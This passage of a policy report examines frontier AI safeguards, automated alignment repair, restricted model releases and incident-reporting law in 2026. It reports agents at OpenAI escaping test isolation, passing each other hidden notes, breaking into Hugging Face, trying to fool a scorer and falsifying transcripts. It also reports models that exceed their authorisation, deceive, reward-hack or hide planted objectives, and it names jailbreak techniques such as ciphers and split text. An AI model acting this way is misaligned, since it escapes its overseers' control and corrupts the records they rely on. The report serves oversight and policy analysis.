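| OpenAI's biological safeguards | Universal jailbreaks against the monitors | OpenAI strengthened the monitors and measured them against these jailbreaks | Not given; testing ran from May to August |
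| OpenAI's biological safeguards | Routes that avoided moderation | OpenAI changed the product's configuration | Not given |
| Anthropic's classifiers | False claims that a person had reviewed the content | Anthropic patched the weakness | Not given |
| Anthropic's classifiers | A universal jailbreak that encoded harmful exchanges | Anthropic restructured the safeguards | Not given |
| Anthropic's classifiers | Ciphers, substituted characters and harmful text split into harmless-looking pieces | Anthropic improved detection and filtering | Not given |

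The speed of a fix is a poor guide to its quality. Anthropic could have blocked only the encoding the testers used, probably quickly, but this would have left similar encodings open. Instead, it rebuilt the safeguards to address the whole class of attacks. The testers also built a system that gradually turned a weak jailbreak into an effective universal one, and Anthropic was still using the result to improve its safeguards when it published.

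NIST (2025) confirmed that CAISI's research had led to concrete improvements but referred readers to the companies for the details, so most of what the public knows about the fixes comes from the companies that made them.

### Choosing what to change

Suppose a model can find serious flaws in software that many hospitals use. The developer can train it to refuse such work, put a filter in front of it, offer it only to trusted security companies, or help the software's makers repair the flaws before the model comes out.

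| Countermeasure | Main advantage | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Retraining the model | Stays with the model wherever someone runs it | Can harm other abilities, and further training can undo it |
| Filters and monitoring | The developer can update them quickly | The ability remains, and filters also stop harmless requests |
| Staged access | Fewer people can misuse the model | Some defenders have to wait too |
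| Warning defenders and repairing software | Also protects against other models and human attackers | Depends on people the developer does not control |

A filter can block far more harmless requests than harmful ones, even if it is rarely wrong. If a model receives a million programming requests a day and 100 of them are harmful, a filter that blocks 99% of the harmful requests and 1% of the others will block 99 harmful requests and almost 10,000 harmless ones. A looser filter would annoy fewer customers but let more harmful requests through.

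When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it accepted many false alarms by deliberately setting its classifiers to block requests that were probably harmless (Anthropic, *Redeploying Fable 5*, 2026). This creates a safety margin, because someone who gets slightly past the filter will usually get only harmless material. The company later sent blocked requests to a less capable model so that customers still received an answer.

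Developers also have to decide which weaknesses to fix first. Anthropic has begun working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners to draft a common scale for rating jailbreaks. It would score each jailbreak on how much ability it adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easy it is to turn into a real attack, and how easy it is to find. A shared scale would also help governments, because they and companies could debate a jailbreak's severity using the same four criteria. Anthropic admits that any scoring method will be imperfect.

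### Warning defenders before release

By convention, someone who finds a software flaw tells the software's maintainers and normally waits 90 days before publishing it. If the maintainers release a patch sooner, the finder waits about 45 days after the release so users can install it. A dangerous AI ability calls for similar coordination on a much larger scale, because one model can expose flaws in thousands of programs.

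In April 2026 Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview to about 50 partners that build or maintain important software, under a programme called Project Glasswing. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reported in May that the company and its partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws. While testing the model, Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox, over ten times as many as it had found in an earlier version with Claude Opus 4.6.

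Repairs have been much slower elsewhere. Volunteers maintain many open-source projects, and some asked Anthropic to send its reports more slowly. Anthropic's public dashboard shows that by 2 November 2026 the company had reported 5,087 flaws across 680 projects and knew of patches for 629 of those flaws, or about 12%. Some of the reports had not been independently reviewed and may be false alarms, and the 12% excludes patches Anthropic does not know about. But the programme is clearly finding flaws faster than maintainers are repairing them, and a patch protects only people who install it.

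The dashboard also shows how a company can prove what it knew without revealing a flaw too early. For each finding, Anthropic publishes a hash, a short code calculated from the finding's details. Nobody can practically work out the details from the hash, but once Anthropic publishes the details, anyone can repeat the calculation and check that the company has not changed them.

Since June 2026 Anthropic has also promised to tell the American government about significant jailbreaks and patterns of misuse, and to share the safeguards it builds in response so that officials can test them. It will also give designated agencies earlier access to models that advance abilities relevant to national security. These promises extend disclosure from flaws in other people's software to dangers in the company's own models.

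### Automated repair of known failures

Retraining takes time because researchers have to devise a method, run it and check that it has not caused another problem. Researchers from Anthropic, its fellows programme and the University of California, Berkeley tested whether AI agents could do this work (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*).

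They chose ten failures that tests can already measure:

- deception;
- sycophancy, or giving in to a user's mistaken belief;
- jailbreaks;
- prompt injection;
- power seeking;
- hallucination;
- social bias;
- privacy violations;
- reward hacking, which means exploiting a measure of success instead of doing what the user wants;
- concealing uncertainty.

For each failure, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 tried to improve a small open model of about 2 to 7 billion parameters. They read earlier research, proposed a method, trained the model for about 30 minutes on one chip and received a score from a separate evaluator. They could see each other's results and continued for up to 48 hours. They were not allowed to copy answers from a stronger model.

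The score measures how much of the gap between the original model and a perfect result a method closes:

(new score − original score) / (1 − original score)

If a model starts at 60% on a test and reaches 80%, the method has closed half the gap to 100%. The researchers combined three to five tests with a geometric mean, which multiplies the n results and takes the nth root. A method that closes 90%, 60% and 0% of the gap on three tests scores zero, although its ordinary average is 50%. This stops an agent from winning by improving results on some tests and ignoring another.

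On all ten failures, the leading method also improved results on a test the agents had never seen. The methods the researchers selected for further checks worked on models up to 4.7 times the size of the originals, and mostly worked in simulated conversations. When agents optimised only one test, the improvement did not generalise. A government evaluator could help with such repairs by writing the hidden test and keeping it from the developer until the repair is finished.

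The researchers also collected ideas from 28 people with experience in AI safety, covering seven of the failures. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. The comparison favours the agents, because the 28 people could not test and revise their ideas, and because the agents' result is the best of roughly 150 scored methods, some of which probably scored well by luck.

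In a test closer to commercial practice, Claude Sonnet 5 prepared training data for an early version of the more capable Opus 4.8. After about 60 hours, the resulting model scored 65% in a simulated audit of the ten failures, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released. The training needed only about 2,400 examples. This is encouraging for failures that people already know how to measure. But somebody still has to discover a latent risk before an agent can repair it because, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge, the agents have nothing to work towards when a failure has no test.

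The repair agents also need supervision. A monitor flagged 39 of 1,601 methods for cheating. Most were unchanged methods resubmitted in the hope of scoring higher by chance, while others imitated the format of a test or disguised a forbidden plan. None of the 39 were among the methods the researchers reported. However, Opus 4.8 both proposed the methods and checked them, so the monitor may share some of the agents' blind spots.

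### What a clean retest can establish

Suppose a model gives a dangerous answer in 12 of 400 trials, a rate of 3%. The developer changes the model, and the next 400 trials produce no dangerous answers. The change has almost certainly helped, because if the rate were still 3%, the chance of 400 clean trials would be 0.97^400, or about one in 200,000. But the true rate could be as high as about 3/400, or 0.75%, at 95% confidence, which would mean up to 7,500 dangerous answers in a million similar requests. To lower that upper limit to 0.01%, the evaluators would need about 30,000 independent trials without a dangerous answer.

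These trials have to use new prompts. If the developer trained the model on the original 400, a clean result on them may only show that the model has learned them. The evaluators should also include harmless requests, since a model that refused everything would pass the safety test. To avoid making the model less useful, Chen and colleagues rejected any method that clearly reduced its scores in mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions.

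Even a carefully designed retest covers only one kind of situation. After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI strengthened its controls and later tested whether GPT-6 Astra would access prohibited systems when given a difficult task. The National CIO Review's *OpenAI’s Astra Model Reaches ‘Critical’ Cybersecurity Level* reports that Astra kept to its task, while GPT-5.6 Sol tried to reach decoy systems in 56% of comparable tests. But in AISI's simulation, Astra carried out unrequested supply-chain attacks much more often than Sol. A developer relying on either test alone would have misjudged how Astra behaves in general.

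### How a fix can hide a fault

A fix can improve test results without removing the cause of the problem. Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for example, use the same underlying model, but Fable 5 has much stronger safeguards. Fable 5 still has the ability to hack behind its filters. This is sensible as long as everyone involved knows the ability remains, because the developer can then protect the weights and watch for attempts to bypass the filters. A developer that recorded the ability as removed might neglect both precautions.

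Retraining can hide a fault without removing it. Suppose a developer penalises a model whenever its written reasoning mentions cheating. The model may stop cheating or only stop mentioning it, and the developer sees the same improvement in both cases. In an Anthropic experiment with a planted objective, further training taught the model to deny the objective when questioned but did not remove it.

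A model could also learn to behave well only when it recognises a test. In their work with larger models, Chen and colleagues therefore rejected methods that made the models more aware of being tested. They also cite research in which training a model to behave more consistently reinforced its existing bad tendencies.

*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) argues that automated research could make such mistakes harder to notice. The research might look convincing but contain systematic errors that neither people nor AI agents detect, leaving a developer confident in a fix that has failed. This argument concerns future research and is not an experimental finding. It applies most to work that is hard to check. Evaluators can reduce the danger by testing the repaired model in new situations and with safeguards off, and by checking whether a little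 further training brings the old behaviour back.

### When the release itself was limited

A developer that cannot fix a model well enough can release it to fewer people or withhold it. Both happened in 2026, and the American government intervened in one case.

| Model | Restriction | Who decided | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | Selected organisations only, from April | Anthropic | The model's ability to find and exploit software flaws |
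| Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Offline from 12 June; Fable returned on 1 July | The Commerce Department barred foreign nationals; Anthropic then closed access for everyone | A report of a way around Fable's safeguards |
| GPT-6 Astra | Strongest hacking functions for a small group, from September | OpenAI | The company's tests of hacking ability |
| GPT-6.1 Astra | No release | OpenAI | The company's tests of whether the model kept to its authority and reported its actions honestly |

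#### Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview from the public because, it said in May, no company had safeguards strong enough to prevent severe misuse of such a model. External tests supported its view of the danger. Anthropic made the decision itself, but the White House tried to influence who else got access. The Next Web's *White House opposes Anthropic’s plan to expand Mythos access to 70 companies* reported, citing Bloomberg, that officials concerned about security and computing power opposed a plan to bring the total to about 120 organisations. Anthropic denied that it lacked computing power, according to Axios' *Washington has a new Anthropic problem* (2026).

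The objection did not stop the expansion for long. On 2 June, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced that about 150 more organisations would join, following several weeks of work with the government and others. A week later, Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public. In the month before the release, the company had doubled the number of researchers and engineers working on safeguards, but a month was still a short time to solve a problem that it had recently said no company had solved.

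#### Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Before Fable 5's release, the American government, the British institute and others spent thousands of hours attacking its safeguards, and none found a universal jailbreak. Then researchers at Amazon, which offers Anthropic's models to its cloud customers, found a narrower way to make Fable 5 identify software flaws. In one case it also wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw. Washington Examiner's *Amazon researchers used Anthropic AI to find cybersecurity weaknesses* (2026), citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that the finding reached the White House after Amazon's chief executive became involved.

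On 12 June the Commerce Department barred foreign nationals, wherever they lived, from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order also covered Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic could not check every user's nationality, so it shut both models down for everyone. The law firm Greenberg Traurig knew of no earlier case in which the US had used export controls this way.

In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic objected that the order gave no details of the danger and that it had received only verbal evidence. It later reported that several weaker models could find the same flaws and every model it tried could write the same demonstration code. If that is right, the bypass added little to what criminals could already do.

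The government's side is less well documented. White House adviser David Sacks wrote that officials had asked Anthropic's chief executive to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that he refused, according to The Executive Brief's *White House export controls shut Anthropic’s Fable 5*. The same article cites a Semafor report that officials suspected a Chinese-linked group of using the bypass, although the evidence was unclear. Such use would have made the case more urgent without making the model's answers more dangerous than those of its competitors.

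Anthropic trained a new classifier, which it says blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases but also blocks harmless programming requests more often. Anthropic also says CAISI tested the old and new safeguards and judged both extraordinarily strong. If CAISI considered the old safeguards that strong, the order is hard to explain as a response to generally weak protection.

The Commerce Department allowed some American organisations to use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the controls on 30 June. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick referred to a new evaluation of "diversion risks", the danger that the models would reach the wrong users, according to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. Anthropic had agreed to look actively for security risks, work with the government on protocols for these and future models, and report malicious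 activity, as Sobhan (2026) reports in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*. Lutnick could impose the controls again if the company broke these commitments. The government thus obtained much more than a fix for one weakness, without the clear legal procedure that Anthropic says should govern such decisions.

Sobhan reports that the government also asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners and delay its full release. OpenAI complied, but Sam Altman said the process was not ideal.

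#### GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI restricted GPT-6 Astra under its own safety policy. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that OpenAI expanded its tests and paused internal work that did not meet stricter security rules while it assessed whether the model had reached the Critical level for hacking. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) explains that the company classified the model as Critical after further tests. OpenAI began the release two days later.

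OpenAI first gave a small group of testers access to Astra's most advanced hacking functions, and planned to offer them later to more people who defend computer systems. For everyone else, the safeguards can interrupt a suspicious task. According to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026), a person using ChatGPT or the programming tool Codex may be able to review the flagged action, but a task running through the API stops. In OpenAI's jailbreak tests, Astra refused 91.5% of prohibited requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Monitoring and account bans are still needed because 8.5% of the requests got through.

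Limiting access would have been less useful for GPT-6.1 Astra, because its main fault could affect honest users. OpenAI had planned to release the model in October 2026 to do more work without human help. Mediafax's *OpenAI abandonează GPT-6.1 Astra înainte de lansare*, relaying a Reuters report, says the model did not reliably stay within its authorisation or tell users accurately what it had done. It also reportedly behaved more deceptively than its predecessor. Saachi Jain, who leads OpenAI's safety systems, said it had improved in other ways, such as being less inclined to avoid tasks.

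OpenAI confirmed on 28 September that it had dropped the release of GPT-6.1 and gave no new date. It based the decision on internal tests, and the news reports do not mention a government order. AISI's test of the later GPT-6.2 Astra measured hacking ability, so it does not show whether OpenAI has fixed the faults that led it to shelve GPT-6.1.

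## How incidents are reported and what is learned from them

Testers can look only for failures they have thought of, under conditions they have chosen. Accidents reveal some of the failures they missed, but outsiders can learn from an accident only if someone reports it. At the end of November 2026, companies were still deciding for themselves how, when and what to report, as Fischer and Presta (2026) observed in *AI Goes Off Script*.

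### What a reporting system needs

Companies need a definition of an incident to know what to report. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) counts both events that caused real-world harm and near misses, which could have caused harm but did not. If a firewall stops an agent from leaving its test environment, nobody is harmed, but the attempt shows what could happen if the firewall fails. According to the study, there was no agreed definition of an AI incident as of July 2025.

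The system also needs a deadline for reports. A short one gets warnings out quickly but can distract engineers who are still trying to stop the damage. In *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, Arnold and Llerena (2026) suggest that a company still dealing with an incident could send a brief notice first and a full report once the incident is over. They also want reports to reach officials who can assess and act on them, because a report that stays in a state office with limited authority takes effort and changes little. Employees who fear dismissal and companies that fear lawsuits also need some protection when they report.

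Finally, somebody has to turn the report into a new test. After its own accident in July 2026, AISI did this within about two months by testing GPT-6 Astra in a simulation. But AISI was both the victim of the mistake and the designer of the test, whereas a company's report first has to reach the people who design the tests.

### Two months of warnings at OpenAI

The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 followed a series of near misses that began in the spring, according to OpenAI's technical report. On 8 May, an agent in a training run was given a task that depended on files it could not reach. It tried and failed to get onto the internet through Artifactory, a program that OpenAI used to supply its agents with software packages. Within days, other agents were using Artifactory to leave each other notes. On 26 May, agents reached the internet, and around the same time an internal team noticed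 both the notes and the forbidden internet access.

On 27 June a security tool raised an alarm. Staff traced the activity to a hacking test called ExploitGym and advised that the test did not have to stop. A week later Artifactory crashed, and staff found that agents had gained administrator control of it. They took it offline, rebuilt it and told its maker about the flaw. OpenAI restarted its hacking tests on 7 July. According to the company, the leaders responsible for handling incidents did not yet understand the significance of the notes.

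Agents were back on the internet the next day. They found Hugging Face login credentials that people had left exposed online. Between 11 and 13 July, they used these credentials and flaws in Hugging Face's systems to take over parts of those systems. They downloaded four private code repositories and some private data.

Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion without OpenAI's help, as KQED, a Californian public broadcaster, reported. Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July. OpenAI contacted it the next day, but only as a customer worried about its own data. On 19 July, another alarm led OpenAI's staff to agents that were attacking OpenAI's own systems. The staff found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and told Hugging Face on 20 July and the public on 21 July.

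OpenAI acted quickly once it had made the connection, so a shorter deadline for reporting the break-in would have changed little. A duty to report near misses might have helped more. If OpenAI had been obliged to report the internet access of 26 May within 15 days, a government would have known about it by 10 June, a month before the attack. That government would still have had to recognise the danger, which OpenAI's staff had failed to do. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) described several warnings that the company missed or failed to act on, and OpenAI accepts that some early signals could have led to an earlier response.

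### What the outside review added

OpenAI invited three outside researchers from METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) report that roughly 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, although OpenAI had meant to isolate them from one another. About 700 of the agents joined the attack.

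The review also changed the explanation for the attack. OpenAI (2026) had first announced that the agents broke in to get the test solutions. Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents were mainly trying to find out how the automatic scorer worked. OpenAI had unintentionally given many of them impossible tasks. The agents had already worked out how to generate the flags that counted as correct answers, but they wrongly believed that the scorer would read their transcripts and reject a flag obtained by cheating, so they were looking for a way to make cheating look legitimate.

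Checking that every task has a legitimate solution removes one reason for agents to cheat, whereas better protection for the answers would have done little about agents that already had them. The review also found that agents had falsified parts of about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated. The changes were small, but they matter because evaluators rely on transcripts to find out what an agent did.

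METR and Redwood took no payment, but OpenAI could redact non-public information and set the limits of the inquiry. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the company asked the reviewers to look only at the week from 7 to 13 July. The earlier training incidents, OpenAI's own investigation and its planned repairs were out of scope. The public therefore has only OpenAI's account of why the test continued after the alarm of 27 June.

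METR has since called for independent investigations of root causes, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. Investigators would try to trace the misbehaviour to particular training runs and judge whether the developer's fixes address the cause. METR admits this could take weeks or months, and suggests that a narrower investigation could establish the basic facts sooner.

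### New rules and pauses at OpenAI

On 25 July OpenAI stopped all training and use of the internal research model that had driven most of the attack, and of models derived from it. It also tightened the isolation of its test environments and extended automatic monitoring of agents' reasoning and actions to more of its training and testing. The monitors are supposed to notify staff within 30 minutes of concerning activity. Staff are on call day and night for the most serious alerts, and OpenAI expects them to pause the work if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that an alert is false.

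On 27 June the test continued because nobody saw a sufficient reason to stop it. Under the new rule, it would stop unless somebody could show that the alarm was mistaken. OpenAI says its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That is plausible, but the company already knows what this attack looked like, and the next one may leave different traces.

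OpenAI paused development of its most advanced models again in September because of shortcomings in alignment, meaning how reliably a model does what its developer intends. 島田 (2026), in *OpenAI幹部が明かす“AI暴走事故”の教訓*, reports on a 7 October briefing by Chris Lehane, the company's chief global affairs officer. Lehane distinguished pausing from pacing, arguing that a developer that monitors and corrects a model during training can sometimes slow down instead of stopping.

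OpenAI had also reviewed older records. By 26 September it had notified more than 100 organisations of unexpected behaviour by its models, such as getting around someone else's security controls. Lehane said the company had found nothing else on the scale of the Hugging Face incident. OpenAI lets each affected organisation decide whether to publish its case. This respects the victims, some of whom may not want to reveal a weakness, but it means other developers may never hear about most of these cases.

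### Australia and the other disclosures

In June 2026, one of OpenAI's agents gained access to data from Services Australia, which runs the public health insurance scheme Medicare, and to three other systems. OpenAI learned of this in August and told the Australian government in mid-September, according to UA.News' *Australia to consider mandatory reporting of AI incidents*, which cites the Guardian. The government therefore heard about it at least two weeks after OpenAI did and more than ten weeks after the access.

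Prime Minister Anthony Albanese called the effect on privacy minor, and nothing indicated that the AI agent had obtained citizens' personal data. But OpenAI could not determine that for the government, and the agency lost weeks in which it could have checked its own records. The government accepted all 18 recommendations of an urgent review. It will set up an AI safety regulator and consider requiring incidents to be reported by fixed deadlines.

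Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, reports that Anthropic and Meta also disclosed that their models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' live systems. When a practice visa application form failed to load, Anthropic's model found the real form on the State Department's website and submitted it instead, 20 times in May and August. The department processed none of the applications, and Anthropic reported the incident itself.

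The harm was trivial, but Hoefer (2026) writes in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* that the response may matter more than the applications. The Super Intelligence Force said developers must disclose incidents immediately, and it put Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, in charge of designing a reporting process. No federal statute supports that demand yet. Tam's *Emerging Frontier AI Safety Requirements* explains that bills in Congress would require incident reports, but none had become law by late November.

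### Deadlines and thresholds

New York will give frontier developers 72 hours to report an incident, the shortest general deadline of the three main reporting laws for these companies. According to Infobae's *Nueva York exigirá a OpenAI y Anthropic informar en 72 horas* (2026), the period begins when a company establishes that an incident happened or learns facts that make it reasonable to believe one did.

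| Law | What developers report | Deadline | Recipient |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Serious incidents involving models with systemic risk | "Without undue delay" | AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
| California, SB 53 | Critical safety incidents | 15 days; 24 hours if life is in immediate danger | Office of Emergency Services; police or another public safety body in an emergency |
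| New York, RAISE Act, from 1 January 2027 | Critical safety incidents | 72 hours; 24 hours if life is in immediate danger | DIGIT, an office in the Department of Financial Services; police or another public safety body in an emergency |

DIGIT, which receives the reports in New York, is also well placed to learn from them. It will work with a new state research centre at Binghamton University that evaluates advanced AI systems, so a report could lead to a test. Members of the public can also report suspected incidents to DIGIT. A company that breaks the law can be required to pay up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

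Reporting deadlines, however short, apply only to events that meet the definition of an incident. California, New York and Illinois use the same definition of a critical safety incident, which has four categories. Arnold and Llerena point out that three of them require actual harm, such as an injury. The remaining category covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, but only if the deception occurs outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe.

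In July, Arnold and Llerena doubted that the Hugging Face break-in met all these conditions. It had injured nobody, and the public did not know whether the agents had tried to hide what they were doing. On 10 August a Californian official told a hearing that the incident "did not meet the threshold". The METR and Redwood review, which contained evidence of falsified transcripts, came out 16 days later. It might not have changed the official's answer, since the agents seem to have been trying to fool the automatic scorer, not people. But a state that requires a report only after deception is proven will often receive no report, because proving deception takes an investigation.

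The European rules worked better in this case. Bastians and Herbosch (2026) say in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that the incident was reportable and that OpenAI disclosed it to the AI Office. They warn that future incidents may not be reportable. One of the two models involved, GPT-5.6 Sol, was a commercial product, but an accident with a purely internal model could more easily fall under the act's exemption for research and development.

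Reporting deadlines under the EU AI Act depend on which part of the act applies. For high-risk uses of AI, such as hiring, Article 73 requires serious incidents to be reported within 15 days in most cases, 10 if someone dies and 2 in the gravest cases, according to the online guide *EU AI Act serious incident reporting*. The European Commission (2025) states in its draft guidance that Article 73 does not govern the separate reporting duty on developers of general-purpose models. The Code of Practice gives developers that signed it 2 to 15 days to report, including 5 days for a serious cybersecurity breach.

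South Korea requires reports on risk management, which is a much looser duty than reporting each accident within days. In Japan, compulsory reporting of serious harm is still a proposal.

*Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a paper from the AI policy research organisation GovAI, recommends that laws cover near misses and incidents during training, testing and internal use. It also proposes independent investigations of serious cases, rules on which records developers must keep, and checks that developers carry out their repairs. The European rules don't require independent investigations or routine sharing of lessons with other developers. A competitor could therefore repeat OpenAI's mistake even though OpenAI had reported it correctly.

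### Records that cross borders

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose members are mostly rich democracies, runs an AI Incidents Monitor that collects cases from news reports around the world. It has also written a reporting framework, a list of details that countries can record in the same way. The European Commission tries to align its own monitoring with the OECD's. Comparable records make it easier to notice when the same failure has happened in several countries. But a monitor based on news reports cannot include events that no journalist knows about, such as OpenAI's near misses in May and June.

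South Korea also collects reports from the public. The Korea Media and Communications Commission has a project to run a platform where people can report false statements by AI, unethical behaviour, violations of rights and criminal misuse. Korea JoongAng Daily puts the project's budget at 278 million won (about $200,000), less than 0.003% of the 9.9 trillion won the government is spending on AI this year. That may pay for a website and a few staff, but it is unlikely to cover technical investigations of the reports.

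On 25 September 2026, after a summit between President Trump and Xi Jinping, the American government announced a channel with China for AI incidents. Lehane welcomed the moves towards a hotline and noted that rivals had agreed on vital matters during the Cold War. The channel would be most useful if an AI agent from one country broke into systems in the other, because the victim might otherwise mistake the accident for a deliberate attack by a foreign government. It would do little about near misses that companies have not reported to either government.

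### Liability and candour

Companies reasonably object to compulsory reports because a report can become evidence against them. Latham & Watkins' *European Commission publishes draft guidance reporting serious AI incidents* warns that companies may face civil claims from affected users as well as fines for failing to report. California's attorney general opened an investigation after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face incident. In Australia, the review recommended considering both compulsory reports and a criminal offence for developers who fail to take reasonable steps against harm. If both were adopted, a company's report of an accident could be used to prosecute it. Its lawyers might then advise it to write as little as possible, or its managers might prefer not to investigate.

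People in aviation had to deal with the same fear. In December 1974 a TWA airliner hit a mountain near Washington, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier a United Airlines crew had narrowly escaped the same accident on the same approach. United warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA's crew.

The Federal Aviation Administration then invited pilots to report such near misses, but many did not trust an agency that could suspend their licences. Since 1976 NASA, which cannot punish pilots, has collected the reports through its Aviation Safety Reporting System. Its staff remove names and other identifying details before they share a report. A pilot who reports an unintentional violation within ten days can usually avoid a fine or suspension, but the protection does not cover accidents or crimes. The system has received more than two million reports.

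This history supports the companies on one point, since pilots became more willing to report once the recipient was neutral and the report could not easily be used against them. But it does not support relying on voluntary reporting alone, because the confidential system operates alongside a compulsory one, under which American airlines must notify accident investigators immediately of any accident. *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting* (Dixon and Frase, 2024) draws on other sectors' systems and recommends a similar combination for AI.

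According to the AI Incident Database, a public collection of AI failures, aviation owes much of its safety record to the systematic study of accidents and incidents. Better engines, navigation and training also helped, and the number of reports cannot show how much of the improvement came from reporting.

AI companies that report incidents already have some protections. California exempts incident reports from public records requests. According to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, the European Commission says reporting a serious incident is not an admission of wrongdoing. GovAI recommends trying out safe harbours, which would shield a company from some legal consequences of reporting early and candidly. A safe harbour could reasonably protect the report itself without excusing the harm, so victims could still sue using other evidence.

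Voluntary reporting also discourages candour. Arnold and Llerena observe that companies that volunteer information attract more scrutiny than those that stay silent. A duty on every developer reduces this disadvantage. That may be one reason why OpenAI asked California to strengthen its law after the incident, a request reported in The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*.

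Confidentiality would be harder to keep in AI than in aviation. NASA can hide one pilot among hundreds of thousands, but only a handful of companies train frontier models, and a competitor could often guess from a description of the test which one had the accident. Arnold and Llerena suggest combining anonymous reports from several companies. This would protect the reporters better, but it would also remove details that a developer may need in order to avoid the same accident.

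## What industry participation changes

Companies take part in almost every stage of a joint risk management system. They supply the models, comment on the rules, pay some of the evaluators and fix the faults. Government evaluators could do much less without this help, but a company that helps design the tests for its own models may make those tests easier to pass.

### What companies bring and what they gain

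Only developers can provide unreleased models or versions with the safeguards switched off. They also have far more computing power than most government evaluators, and they employ the engineers who trained the models. Their records of past failures may be the hardest contribution to replace. For example, governments could have learned about the near misses before the Hugging Face break-in only from OpenAI.

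In return for taking part, companies get early warning of faults, such as the flaw that CAISI found in ChatGPT Agent. They gain legitimacy, because they can tell customers and politicians that a government has tested their safeguards. They also get a say in the rules, which may burden smaller rivals more than the participants.

David Sacks, who co-chairs President Trump's science and technology council, objected to a plan that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published on 30 November 2026. According to Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026), a repost of an Axios article, Sacks called the plan "regulatory capture" because large companies can absorb the fixed costs of compulsory tests and audits, while the makers of many small custom models cannot. If those costs were $20 million a year for every developer, they would equal 0.1% of revenue for a company with $20 billion a year, but 40%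 for one with $50 million.

Rules can avoid much of this problem by exempting small developers, as the European compute threshold does for duties on systemic risk. But this leaves a gap, since anyone can download a small open model and remove its safeguards.

Amodei had asked for a narrow exemption from competition law so that developers could coordinate on safety. Fladgate's *AI Round-Up* (2026) reports that Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, was "deeply suspicious" of companies that seek such exemptions while lobbying for new rules, and warned that this could look like "moat digging". In the Tom's Hardware article *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem*, Max von Thun of the Open Markets Institute, which campaigns against monopolies, said that many of the companies' safety concerns were sincere, but that cheaper competitors also threatened their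 business. The article cites a Mozilla estimate that the best models with public weights were only a little over four months behind the leading closed American ones.

Outsiders can check whether a proposal would restrict the company that makes it, which is easier than judging the company's sincerity. Amodei's proposal would restrict his own company by making developers wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to build the next one. He also suggested letting the government block training or releases.

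Regulatory capture happens when a public overseer comes to serve the interests of the industry it oversees. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) names three conditions that make it more likely: rapid innovation, an industry that knows more than its regulators, and resources concentrated in a few companies. Frontier AI meets all three. As *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) points out, capture doesn't require corruption. Officials who know they lack expertise ask experts for help, and many of those experts work for the companies.

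### Which risks count

Companies can influence a risk management system before anyone tests a model by helping to decide which dangers it covers. In interviews for *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024), 15 of 17 AI policy experts named agenda-setting as a way the industry gains influence.

Independent experts drafted the European Code of Practice between autumn 2024 and July 2025, with almost 1,000 participants. Developers of general-purpose models could also discuss the drafts with the experts in separate workshops. Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, two groups that monitor lobbying, complained that most other participants had much less access.

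Early drafts of the code listed large-scale discrimination among the main systemic risks. The third draft, in March 2025, made it optional to consider, and it is not among the four risks that every signatory must now examine. The change saved developers work, but that doesn't prove their lobbying caused it. There is also a reasonable argument for the change, since discrimination often depends more on where an organisation uses a model than on how advanced the model is. Meta's refusal to sign also suggests that the industry didn't get everything it wanted.

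In Japan, an expert group is revising the ten pages on risk in the government's voluntary guidelines for AI businesses, while a separate Cabinet Office group reviews the AI law. According to 日本時事新聞's *AIリスク見直しのWG、3回の会合で分類案へ 事務局資料は3回とも非公開* (2026), five of the expert group's nine members come from Ubie, SoftBank, Rakuten, Tokio Marine and ugo, and a sixth from the consultancy Deloitte Tohmatsu. The other three are the chairman, who is a retired professor, a lawyer from a deep learning association, and the head of a group concerned with technology for older people. The expert group probably knows a lot about failures in everyday business, but it has fewer people to speak for workers or for people who never chose to use AI.

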